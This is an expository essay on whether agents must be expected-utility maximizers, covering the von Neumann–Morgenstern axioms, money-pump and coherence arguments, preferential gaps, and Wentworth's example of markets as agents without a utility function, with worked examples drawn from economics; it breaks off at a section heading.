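# Agents without a utility function: systems that escape the standard definition of agency, and how the definition can be widened

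## What does it mean to define an agent as a utility maximizer?

In decision theory, an agent is a system that pursues goals, meaning that it acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others across a range of circumstances. The standard formal account equates agents with systems that maximize expected utility. Such a system behaves as though it had assigned a number to every possible outcome and always chose the action whose outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability. Economists and game theorists have built on this account since the 1940s, and much theoretical work on artificial intelligence also uses it. However, some systems seem to pursue goals even though no such assignment of numbers fits their behavior.

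Many things fall between a rock, which is plainly not an agent, and a person, who plainly is. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on a rising scale of agency and asks what increases along it. The thermostat ranks lowest because it reaches its target only while the equipment around it stays as the installer left it. If someone rewires it to run a cooling unit instead of the heating, each drop in temperature makes it call for more cooling, and the room gets colder and colder.

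The bacterium *E. coli* is a harder case. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, the independent AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described how it finds food. Molecules on the cell's surface gain phosphate groups when they meet sugar and lose them at a steady rate, and another mechanism returns the number of phosphate groups to a baseline if the sugar level stays constant. The number therefore tracks whether sugar is increasing or decreasing as the cell moves. The cell keeps swimming while sugar is increasing, and when sugar starts to decrease, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring a tray of bacteria to a dropped sugar cube. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information and making decisions, but they model it with equations that have a few feedback loops and no term for a goal.

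People talk about financial markets as if they had beliefs and aims beyond those of their traders. Whether this is literally true depends on what an agent is. A characterization of agency, which is a formal statement of what all effective goal-seeking systems have in common, would help settle such cases. The leading candidate is expected utility maximization.

### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

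The account starts with a set of outcomes, each of which describes the world in every respect that matters to the agent. Actions rarely lead to one outcome for certain, so the theory works with lotteries, which assign each outcome a probability such that the probabilities add up to 1. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) gives the example of leaving an umbrella at home, which might be a lottery with a 0.8 chance of getting wet and a 0.2 chance of staying dry.

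A preference relation records how the agent compares lotteries. The notation L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M. If L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not, the agent strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between L and M. Bales reads these relations as facts about behavior, meaning what the system would choose if offered both options. On that reading, the theory needs no view about the system's internal workings.

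A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = Σ L(x) · u(x), summed over all outcomes x.

Suppose the chance of rain is 80%, and that staying dry with empty hands has utility 10, staying dry under an umbrella 7, and getting wet 0. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.2 · 10 + 0.8 · 0 = 2, and taking it has an expected utility of 7. The average value of a bet is calculated the same way, so a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails is worth £3. Utilities replace pounds because people care about more than money.

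Nothing so far explains why an agent's preferences should fit any such formula. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that they do if they satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Someone choosing between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo either ranks one above the other or regards them as exactly equal.
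2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
3. Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture is worse. Someone who ranks £10 above £5, and £5 above a broken leg, will give up a sure £5 for a gamble on £10 if the chance of a broken leg is small enough, and will refuse if it is large.
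4. Independence: if L ≻ M, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference in place. Someone who prefers an orange to an apple also prefers a coin toss between an orange and a plum to a coin toss between an apple and a plum.

If all four conditions hold, there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Conversely, every expected-utility maximizer satisfies all four, so a system that breaks any one of them falls outside the definition. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so au + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences as u, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures.

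The proof shows what each axiom contributes. For any outcome x between the best and the worst, the agent can compare x with a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. When p is near 0 the agent prefers x, and when p is near 1 it prefers the gamble. Completeness and continuity guarantee a value of p at which the agent is indifferent, and that value becomes u(x). Independence allows each outcome in a larger lottery to be replaced with its matching gamble without changing the agent's ranking, and transitivity preserves the ranking across the whole series of replacements. The result is a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is the average of the u values, weighted by the probabilities of the original outcomes. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

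The result is only that the system behaves as if it were maximizing a utility function. The system does not need to contain any numbers, and it can like anything. Even a rock has a utility function in this sense, a constant one that ranks all outcomes equally, so the definition does not distinguish agents from everything else. It is a claim that all effective goal-seeking takes the form of utility maximization, and the interesting counterexamples are systems that seek goals effectively in some other way.

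### Money pumps and the coherence argument

The usual reason to expect a real system to satisfy the axioms is that breaking them leaves it worse off. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The waiter is about to serve mushroom, and the diner pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to exchange the pineapple for onion at no charge, and the diner accepts. The diner also accepts a free exchange of onion for mushroom, and ends up with the original mushroom pizza and one penny less.

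This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the system but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. The diner has followed a dominated strategy, since refusing every trade would have led to the same pizza and saved the penny. Any of the six strict orderings of the three toppings would have prevented the loss, so avoiding it doesn't require the diner to favor a particular topping.

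The same reasoning can produce quantities. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost three apples for nothing, because she gave up four apples for each orange she gained and got back only two or three for each orange she traded away. Yudkowsky argues that if no consistent set of exchange rates fits a trader's deals, the trader could have rearranged them to end up with more of some fruit and no less of any other. Given consistent rates, choosing a common unit is enough to define a utility function.

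A diner with some foresight can escape the pizza pump as told. Having bought the pineapple, the diner can see that accepting onion will lead to a further swap for mushroom, and pineapple is better than mushroom. So the diner stops at pineapple, having paid a penny for a real improvement. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that foresight defeats the standard version and constructs another that it does not defeat. In terms of pizza, the diner now starts with onion and knows the full list of offers in advance:

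1. The diner may pay a penny to keep the onion slice and end the matter.
2. A diner who refuses may take pineapple and end it there.
3. A diner who refuses again may take mushroom or keep the onion for free.

The diner reasons backward from the last offer, where they would take mushroom over onion. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to mushroom, so the diner would accept pineapple, which they prefer. Refusing the first offer would then lead to pineapple. The diner prefers onion to pineapple by more than a penny, so they pay a penny for onion. Looking ahead causes this loss, since refusing all three offers would have left the diner with the same slice for free. However, Gustafsson assumes that the diner decides at each point by what is still attainable and ignores offers already refused.

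From cases like these, writers on AI have drawn a general conclusion about capable systems. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, reconstructs the reasoning, the coherence argument, along these lines:

1. If no utility function fits a system's choices, the system is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable systems do not follow dominated strategies.
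3. So some utility function fits the choices of every sufficiently capable system.

Many of these writers also infer that such systems will be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) explains goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. This does not follow from maximizing utility alone, since the rock maximizes its constant utility function without favoring any outcome.

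Bales doubts the second step. A money pump does harm only if somebody runs it, and anyone who wants to exploit a system can usually find an easier way, such as giving it false information or using superior economic power. Bales also points to company boards. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have a consistent ranking, but the board, voting by majority, prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards work under heavy commercial pressure and still vote by majority, so either being exploitable does them little harm or the benefits of voting outweigh that harm. Removing every inconsistency also takes computation and effort that could have gone into something more useful.

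These are good reasons to weaken the step, though not to drop it. Some cycles cost an agent money even when no one is exploiting it. Yudkowsky repeats Steve Omohundro's example of a traveler who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so keeps paying for taxis between them. Levine makes the more modest claim that competition may, over time, select for agents that are well modeled as maximizing an objective. Bales similarly concludes that there is pressure toward behavior that approximates expected-utility maximization, strongest in the situations a system meets often.

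### What the theorems establish

Thornley challenges the first step. Authors who assert it usually cite "coherence theorems", but Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not yield step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Contains nothing about dominated strategies |
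| Savage | The same kind of result, but with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | Contains nothing about dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another result of the same kind | Contains nothing about dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the probability axioms, or it updates them by a rule other than conditionalization | Constrain beliefs, not preferences |
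| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | Concerns neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive chance | Assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a system must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. If we assume that preferences are complete and transitive, it supports something very like that claim. But it doesn't apply to systems with incomplete preferences, so it can't show that they will choose dominated strategies.

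Many readers objected to Thornley's title more than to the survey. In the comments, one said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is obviously a coherence theorem. Another compared the thesis to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because one can question the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem. Common usage partly supports them. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, uses the term for any theorem that an agent's beliefs or behavior must be viewable as consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". Levine also calls the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem a coherence theorem. Thornley answers that none of these theorems, whatever one calls them, has the first step as its conclusion.

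A better reply is that the argument combines money pumps with the representation theorem, so the theorem doesn't have to establish the conclusion alone. The pumps show that a system that violates an axiom will end up worse off, and the theorem then derives a utility function from the axioms. Bales sets out the argument in this form, with one pump for each axiom, and Gustafsson tries to supply the pumps in his book.

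Put this way, the argument is valid, but it is no longer purely mathematical, and it is no stronger than the weakest of its money pumps. Continuity has no true money pump. Suppose someone prefers a pleasant evening to a dull one and a dull evening to disaster, but will not trade the dull evening for any gamble on the pleasant one that carries a risk of disaster, however slight. This person will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of disaster, a penny to remove a 0.01% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. That may look odd, but the person gets a little more safety for each penny, so there is no guaranteed loss. Gustafsson therefore calls the argument almost a money pump. Bales suggests that we could give up continuity, since workable formal models exist without it, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

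Transitivity is less secure than the pizza example suggests. The example rules out strict cycles, but the theorem needs the relation "at least as good as" to be transitive, which is a stronger condition. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee, and between coffee and water, but strictly prefers tea to water, has no strict cycle and still violates transitivity. Omohundro argued in 2007 that avoiding vulnerabilities is enough to make a system an expected-utility maximizer, and Thornley accuses him of confusing the two conditions. Gustafsson gives further money-pump arguments for the stronger condition, but Thornley observes that these, like the ones for independence and continuity, assume completeness. If completeness fails, these arguments no longer support the other axioms.

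### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness can seem too trivial to need an argument. A system offered two options has to do something, and whatever it does seems to show either a preference or indifference. A system that always takes the same option would prefer it, and one that sometimes takes each would be indifferent.

Thornley replies that a system can lack a preference in two ways, and that slightly improving one of the options shows which. An ordinary person has no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. Adding a bill to the first pot makes the person prefer it, and removing one makes the person prefer the second pot. The person is indifferent between the original pots, because any change to either one, however small, creates a preference.

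Someone may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may not change this, even though the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. A person has a preferential gap between two options when they have no preference between them and some small improvement to one of them doesn't give the person a preference. In symbols, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, whereas both hold under indifference.

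No utility function can reproduce this pattern. If it assigned the egg and the album the same number, the extra dollar would create a preference, and if it assigned them different numbers, the person would have preferred one from the start. Having to choose does not remove the gap in the person's preferences, since they can pick one arbitrarily without regarding the two as equal.

The difference between indifference and a gap can show up in behavior as well as in introspection. In the discussion of the post, Thornley describes how an observer could detect a gap in a system known to like money. The observer first offers a choice between A and B, and then offers to exchange A for B. If the system takes A and then agrees to the exchange, it has no strict preference between them. The observer then offers to exchange B for A plus one dollar. An indifferent system accepts, because it gains a dollar.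 If the system declines, it has a gap. The test requires the observer to know how the system sees the options. If the system also cares about how many exchanges it has made, for instance, a refusal proves nothing about A and B.

It is also unclear how common such gaps are among capable systems. One critic asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system that had incomplete preferences and did not seem "very dumb", and other readers pointed to Wentworth's work on markets. Some participants argued that gaps are to be expected because comparing every pair of options takes computation, and a system that fills its gaps by guessing may end up with cyclic preferences, which are worse. Thornley and Gustafsson disagree about whether a system can keep its gaps without being exploited by a money pump of a different design.

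### Testing the definition on real systems

In 2019 Wentworth proposed testing the definition of an agent as a scientist would test a hypothesis. The researcher chooses a real system that looks like an agent, applies the formal definition to it, and checks whether the definition fits. If it does, the researcher learns what the system wants and how it models the world. If it does not, and the system still looks like an agent, the definition is probably at fault. The researcher then finds the assumption that failed and generalizes the definition to do without it.

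The proposal grew out of Wentworth's attempt to find the utility function of a financial market, which he recounts on AXRP. According to the efficient market hypothesis, traders can hardly ever extract sure profits from a market, and by the coherence argument, a system that nobody can pump for money has a utility function. But Wentworth ran into a known result in economics, the non-existence of a representative agent, which shows that even an ideal market need not behave like a single utility maximizer. The coherence argument relies on a tacit assumption that preferences never depend on how the system reached its present position. Wentworth dropped this assumption and arrived at a wider account in which a committee of utility maximizers replaces the single one.

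To count as a generalization, a new account must do more than fit the cases that the standard definition misses. Wentworth's first test is that it must still apply to all effective goal-seeking systems. Prospect theory, psychologists' description of how people weigh gains, losses and risks, fails this test. It predicts human choices well, but there is no reason to expect a bacterium, a market or a well-designed machine to share those habits. By contrast, there are reasons why any effective goal-seeker should conform to expected utility, at least where its assumptions hold.

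The new account must also give the same answers as the old one wherever the old one worked. Wentworth compares this to general relativity, which reproduces Newton's law of gravitation when speeds and energies are low. The committee account is meant to pass this test because it reduces to a single utility function when a system has no internal state. Internal state here means variables that affect the system's choices but do not appear in the description of outcomes.

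Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected to the whole approach on the grounds that the systems people most want to understand may be very powerful, and that such systems may resemble an ideal agent more than they resemble *E. coli*. Wentworth answers that the ideal is a limit that real systems approach to different degrees, and that only real systems offer clues to what it looks like. A person is closer to the limit than a bacterium, and both are far closer than a rock. Wentworth concedes that a theory drawn only from existing systems will probably be incomplete, since they lack some properties that matter for advanced AI, above all reflection and planned self-modification. Wentworth still expects such a theory to prepare the way for a complete one, as Newton's account of gravitation did for Einstein's.

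A more basic difficulty is that the method requires judging which systems are agents before there is a theory to base the judgment on. Someone has to decide that a market "still looks like" an agent after it fails the formal test. Resistance to money pumps is not enough to decide this, since a rock cannot be pumped either. On a view like the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", calling something an agent is only a convenient way of predicting it, so several incompatible descriptions of the same bacterium might work equally well. Wentworth disagrees, and maintains that some physical systems objectively implement a particular probabilistic model of the world while others do not. Until somebody works that out for goals as well as for beliefs, the counterexamples rest partly on intuition. They are still useful, because each exposes a particular assumption in the utility-based account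 that lets a system fall outside the definition while still acting like an agent.

One such assumption is a fixed list of outcomes. Bales describes an agent that starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to get an apple again. The agent ends up three pennies poorer, but if "an apple at time 3" is a different outcome from "an apple at time 1", it may simply be getting what it wants at each moment. Relabeling outcomes this way lets one fit a utility function to any behavior, so the definition rules out some behavior only once someone has settled what the outcomes are. Markets escape the definition when the outcomes are their total holdings, because what a market does next also depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders.

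Systems with preferential gaps, as in the example of the egg and the album, can violate completeness. Systems that care about what might have happened as well as what does happen can violate independence, because an unrealized possibility can change how much they value the outcome they get.

The remaining assumption is that preferences stay constant. Gustafsson holds them fixed throughout every decision problem. Otherwise, a series of losing trades would show only that the agent had changed its mind. A democracy's preferences can change at elections. In Bales's example, one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Each government may be consistent during its own term, but the state's preferences across the three terms form a cycle.

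## Why can a market have no utility function?

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) uses financial markets as its leading example of a system that is hard to exploit but need not have a utility function. Traders want different things, so as wealth shifts among them, the market as a whole begins to accept deals it used to refuse.

To treat a market as a single system, we need a rule for what it chooses. Suppose an outsider offers to exchange some goods for others. The market accepts if the traders can divide the deal, and trade further among themselves if needed, so that somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. Otherwise it refuses. The outsider deals only in total quantities, so a utility function for the market would assign a number to each combination of totals.

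### Two traders and two goods

Alice and Bob own all the peppers and mushrooms in a small market. Their utility functions are:

- Alice: log10(peppers) + ½ log10(mushrooms)
- Bob: ½ log10(peppers) + log10(mushrooms)

Alice and Bob like both goods, but Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Because of the logarithms, an extra unit matters less to someone who already has many. The value of a mushroom to a trader, measured in peppers, is the marginal utility of mushrooms divided by that of peppers. For Alice it is peppers ÷ (2 × mushrooms), and for Bob it is (2 × peppers) ÷ mushrooms. The two can gain by trading until these values are equal, at which point the market has settled.

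The market can settle in many ways with the same totals of 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. Here are two of them:

| | Alice holds | Bob holds | Value of a mushroom to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is richer | 80 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 20 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 0.8 peppers |
| Bob is richer | 50 peppers, 20 mushrooms | 50 peppers, 80 mushrooms | 1.25 peppers |

An outsider now offers the market one pepper for one mushroom. When Alice is richer, the market accepts, because a mushroom is worth only 0.8 peppers. When Bob is richer, it refuses and would make the opposite trade. No utility function over totals can explain both choices, because it would have to rank 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms above 100 of each to explain the acceptance, but no higher than 100 of each to explain the refusal.

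With equal totals, a mushroom is worth (2 − a)/(1 + a) peppers, where a is Alice's share of the wealth. The value falls from 2 peppers if Bob owns everything to half a pepper if Alice does. This is a special case of a formula that the physicist Eric Smith and the economist Duncan Foley derive for traders of this kind in *Classical thermodynamics and economic general equilibrium theory* (2008).

In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) gives the same two traders a much larger offer, 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice holds 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms while Bob has 6 peppers and 1 mushroom, Alice in effect makes the decision, and she accepts. If Bob instead holds 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms while Alice has 3 peppers and 2 mushrooms, Bob makes the decision, and he refuses.

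This example doesn't rule out a utility function for the market, because the totals differ. The market has about 30,000 peppers when it accepts and about 120,000 when it refuses, and a single consumer might well value extra peppers less after acquiring four times as many. Under Alice's utility function, applied to the totals, the first offer is worth accepting and the second is not, so one utility function fits both decisions. The traders also have not settled at the common price of three peppers per mushroom assumed in the dialogue. By their stated utility functions, a mushroom is worth 0.75 peppers to Alice and 12 to Bob.

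### Why the market resists exploitation

An outsider cannot use the reversal between the two settled markets as a money pump. The outsider would have to buy mushrooms cheaply while Alice is richer and sell them back at a higher price once Bob is richer. That requires shifting wealth from Alice to Bob, which would lower Alice's utility from 2.75 to 2.35. Alice would refuse any deal that did so, and no trade happens in the market if it makes a trader worse off.

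The same reasoning rules out every other pump. No series of deals can leave a settled market with less of one good and no more of any other. Each deal the market accepts leaves every trader at least as well off. If the totals shrank, the traders could have been just as well off at the start with some goods left over, and sharing those out would have made somebody better off. In a settled market, no such improvement is possible.

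A market that has not settled is easier to exploit. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold 50 mushrooms and 50 peppers and cannot trade with each other. A mushroom is worth half a pepper to Alice and two peppers to Bob, so a middleman can buy mushrooms from Alice and sell them to Bob. By offering each of them the worst terms they will accept at every step, the middleman can gain about 10.7 peppers and leave both exactly as well off as before.

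Smith and Foley use a middleman of this kind to measure the value of trade. They work with quasi-linear economies, in which one good serves as money and each extra unit adds the same utility no matter how much a person already has. In these economies, the traders' gains from dealing with each other equal the amount of money they keep the middleman from taking. So a market's resistance to exploitation comes from its internal trading, and is weaker when that trading is poor.

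In the discussion of *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth counts the distribution of wealth as internal because the market cannot choose it, whether or not an outsider can see it. Traders do not spontaneously vote to make Bob richer at Alice's expense, so the market has no preference between the two rows of the table and stays in whichever one it is in. This is his answer to the objection that the market only seems to lack a utility function because the observer has ignored who owns what, which is observable. Soares's dialogue proposes a different way to keep the utility function, which is to redefine outcomes so that they record ownership.

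### When one consumer can stand in for many

In economics, a representative agent is a single consumer whose choices match those of a whole population. If a market has one, that consumer's utility function can serve as the market's.

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman asked when people's combined demand depends only on prices and their total income, not on how that income is divided. His answer, as summarized in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018), was that everyone must have straight and parallel Engel curves. An Engel curve plots how much of a good a person buys at each level of income, at fixed prices. When everyone's curves are straight and parallel, an extra pound leads to the same extra purchases no matter who receives it, so redistributing income does not change total demand. This essentially requires either quasi-linear preferences or identical tastes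 with spending proportions that do not vary with income.

Alice and Bob fail the condition because their Engel curves, though straight, are not parallel. Alice spends two thirds of any wealth on peppers, and Bob spends one third. If wealth worth three peppers passes from Alice to Bob, together they demand one fewer pepper at the same prices. If Bob had Alice's tastes, the market would accept exactly those deals that raise Alice's utility function applied to their combined holdings, so it would have a utility function.

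A market can also have a utility function when people's tastes differ, if the distribution of income never changes. The economist Alan Kirman mentions this case in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). Each person spends fixed proportions of their income on each good and receives a fixed share of total income. If Alice and Bob always had half the wealth each, they would together buy and sell like one consumer with the utility function log10(peppers) + log10(mushrooms), despite their different tastes.

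Muellbauer's *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer* (1976) relaxes Gorman's condition to allow curved Engel curves and differences in taste. The representative consumer's income or utility level then depends on how income is distributed. This is useful for predicting demand, but a utility function over totals can't depend on that distribution.

Some economists think critics make too much of these restrictions. John Cochrane (2023), in *New York Times on HANK, and questions*, points to an old theorem that an economy behaves as if it had one representative consumer even when people differ almost arbitrarily. Its main assumption is complete markets, meaning people can insure against every risk, including losing a job.

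The theorem is compatible with the Alice and Bob example because its representative consumer maximizes a weighted sum of everybody's utility, and the weights depend on who is rich. When Alice is richer, her utility has twice the weight of Bob's, and when Bob is richer, it has half the weight of his. Each weighting describes the market only until wealth moves between them. The same warning appears in the Oxford lecture slides *Lecture 0*, which state that the existence of a representative agent does not make redistribution irrelevant. Cochrane also accepts that without complete insurance the representative consumer "cares about distributions".

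### What the impossibility results establish

The best-known negative result about combined demand is the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, from the 1970s. It concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. Kirman sets out its assumptions. There is a finite number of consumers, each with some of every good to start with and with textbook preferences, so that more is better and mixtures are better than extremes. Their combined excess demand then has three properties:

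1. It changes continuously as prices change.
2. Its total value at any prices is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
3. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

The theorem establishes that there are no other such properties. For any function with these three, some set of ordinary consumers has a combined excess demand that matches it at all prices above some small positive minimum. Mantel showed in 1976 that this remains true even if each person's spending proportions do not vary with income. The economist Yves Balasko objected to the minimum price, arguing that what happens as prices approach zero rules out many of these functions. Kirman does not think this affects the main point.

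As a result, a market of consistent people can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. It may choose bundle x when y was available and, at other prices, choose y when x was available. That resembles the diner with circular tastes in pizza, but it does not amount to a money pump. The theorem compares what the same people would buy at different prices from the same starting holdings. A change in prices makes some of them richer and others poorer, so the two choices can come from different distributions of wealth. To exploit the market, someone would have to lead it through an actual series of trades, and traders would refuse some of them. The theorem therefore shows how little the consistency of individuals constrains a market's demand, but it does not show that the market can be exploited.

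Kirman used the theorem in a broader criticism of representative agents, which economists had adopted partly because they guarantee a unique and stable equilibrium. Even a representative agent that fits current behavior may stop fitting after a change of policy. Kirman cites a model by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe in which new rules on borrowing to buy shares affect only some investors. The market has a different representative agent after the change, so studying the old one gives the wrong prediction.

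Kirman gives an example from the economist Michael Jerison in which two people have fixed shares of total income, and a representative agent makes exactly the choices that they make in aggregate. The representative agent prefers the first of two situations, but both people prefer the second. This result is about welfare, but it also weakens the link between utility functions and goals, because a market can have a utility function that ranks one outcome above another when everyone in the market prefers the reverse.

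Jackson and Yariv's own theorem, despite its title, has less to do with exploitation than any of these. They begin with a family of utility functions V(x; a), where x is what a person receives and a is a characteristic such as aversion to risk. A representative agent exists, in their sense, if there are weights λᵢ, adding up to 1, and some characteristic ā such that for every allocation

Σ λᵢ V(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σ λᵢ xᵢ; ā).

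A representative agent's utility from the average allocation must equal the average of people's utilities. Jackson and Yariv prove that, if utility is continuous in x, this happens only when V(x; a) = c · x + h(a), so utility is linear in the goods received. A concave function like the logarithm fails this condition because dividing goods more unevenly between two people with the same tastes lowers their average utility but leaves their average holdings unchanged. The representative's utility depends only on the average holdings, so it stays the same.

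Most utility functions in economics therefore fail the test, including Alice's and Bob's logarithmic ones. A market made up of Alice and an exact copy of her would also fail, even though its choices fit a utility function over totals. The theorem shows that one cannot usually measure a population's average welfare by looking at an average person, but it does not rule out a utility function that fits the market's choices.

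Jackson and Yariv also consider goods that everyone shares, where the representative's utility must equal the weighted average of everyone's utility from the same x. Here too the group has a utility function, but it may not belong to the same family as the individuals' functions. For example, if each person's relative risk aversion is constant but the levels differ between people, the group's relative risk aversion falls as the shared reward grows.

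None of this literature quite supplies the theorem that Wentworth's argument refers to. One reader of *Why Subagents?*, who had searched for it with the AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd, reported finding no general proof that markets lack a utility function, only a paper that ruled out a restricted form of one. But the basic claim, that a market can lack a utility function, needs only one example, and the Alice and Bob market provides it. Gorman's condition suggests that such markets are normal wherever people's tastes differ.

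### Whether the path matters

The table of Alice's and Bob's holdings compares two markets with different owners. Wentworth's stronger claim is that a single market's later choices depend on the path it has taken. For this to be true, the same starting distribution must be able to lead to different choices.

The final price in a market can depend on the trades made along the way. Suppose Alice and Bob start with 50 mushrooms and 50 peppers each, and a mushroom is worth half a pepper to Alice and two peppers to Bob. Many prices in between would suit both. If Alice first sells Bob 10 mushrooms at 1.5 peppers each, and they then finish trading at the price that balances supply and demand, a mushroom ends up worth about 0.96 peppers. If she instead starts by selling him 15 mushrooms at two thirds of a pepper each, and they finish trading in the same way, a mushroom ends up worth about 1.04 peppers.

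Both traders gain at every step, and the totals stay at 100. Yet when an outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom, the market accepts if the early price was high and refuses if it was low. The difference is small, because starting from 50 of each, voluntary trade between Alice and Bob keeps the final value of a mushroom between roughly 0.96 and 1.04 peppers. For it to reach 0.8 or 1.25, one of them would have to accept a loss.

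Smith and Foley explain why economists often overlook this kind of path dependence. Voluntary trade can end at any of a continuous range of allocations, generally with different prices. Léon Walras, one of the founders of market equilibrium theory, narrowed the range by considering only allocations that people could reach by making every trade at the final price. When Alice and Bob start from 50 of each, this rule always leads to a price of one pepper per mushroom. Real trading seldom follows the rule exactly, because people make deals before anyone knows the final price.

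Path dependence also disappears under some preferences. In a quasi-linear economy, every resting point has the same prices and differs only in who has the money, so history does not affect later choices. Closed economies that meet Gorman's condition also always reach the same prices.

A market that has settled can still be path-dependent when it deals with outsiders. Wentworth gives the example of an offer to buy five Apple shares from a market for $5,000. Any combination of shareholders can supply the shares, and the sellers' wealth changes accordingly. In the vegetable market, suppose Alice has settled with 60 peppers and 30 mushrooms, and Bob with 30 peppers and 60 mushrooms. An outsider then pays 20 peppers for 10 mushrooms. If Alice makes the sale, a mushroom is worth 1.40 peppers after she and Bob finish trading with each other. If Bob makes it, a mushroom is worth about 1.45. The market's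 total holdings are the same in both cases, but a later offer to buy a small piece of mushroom at 1.43 peppers per mushroom would succeed only if Alice had made the first sale.

Traders' final holdings depend on the path the market takes only if somebody gains along the way. If an outside price moves smoothly and traders continually adjust their holdings to it, they make each tiny trade at a price where they are indifferent to it. Nobody's utility changes, so each trader's holdings depend only on the final price. Jumps in price, bargaining and deals of a fixed size give traders gains that depend on the path.

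In financial markets, wealth also moves because traders disagree about the future. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online economics lecture, models two people who trade claims on uncertain outcomes. Their shares of consumption stay constant if they have the same beliefs. Otherwise the shares shift with each outcome, and the share of the person whose beliefs are further from the truth eventually falls close to zero.

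This is history dependence, but a market that has it can still have a utility function. If traders have logarithmic utility and differ only in their beliefs, their shares of wealth behave like the probabilities that a single investor assigns to competing theories and updates as evidence comes in. Wentworth accepts that this works in special cases. It does not work for Alice and Bob, because they disagree about what is worth having.

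### How much ownership matters in practice

Cochrane's main challenge is empirical. A theorem with false assumptions can still be a good approximation, and Cochrane doubts that statistics on the distribution of income or consumption do much to improve forecasts of the whole economy. *Imperfect Risk Sharing and the Business Cycle*, which Cochrane cites, estimates that departures from complete insurance account for only 7% of the variation in US output on average, but about a quarter of the fall in output during the recession of 2007 to 2009. Cochrane also says that financial economists who studied uninsured personal risk to explain puzzles in asset prices found that it was neither large nor variable enough to do so.

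Other economists have stopped relying on representative agents. Their models follow many different households, and the distribution of households helps determine what happens next. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2025) objects that households in these models must forecast the entire distribution to forecast prices, which makes the models extremely hard to solve and assumes unrealistic foresight. Moll wants to replace the assumption about foresight but keep the differences between households.

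The evidence on output suggests that a utility function over totals may describe a market well for long periods and fail when wealth changes hands quickly. It does not show how far real markets depart from utility maximization, because it does not measure how often a market would accept an offer at one time and refuse the same offer at another.

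## Can a richer description of outcomes restore the utility function?

The Alice and Bob market has no utility function over total holdings because its choices also depend on who owns what. The simplest fix is to include ownership in the description of outcomes. If the description includes everything that affects a system's choices, the system's preferences no longer depend on how it reached an outcome, and a utility function might fit them.

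### Splitting states

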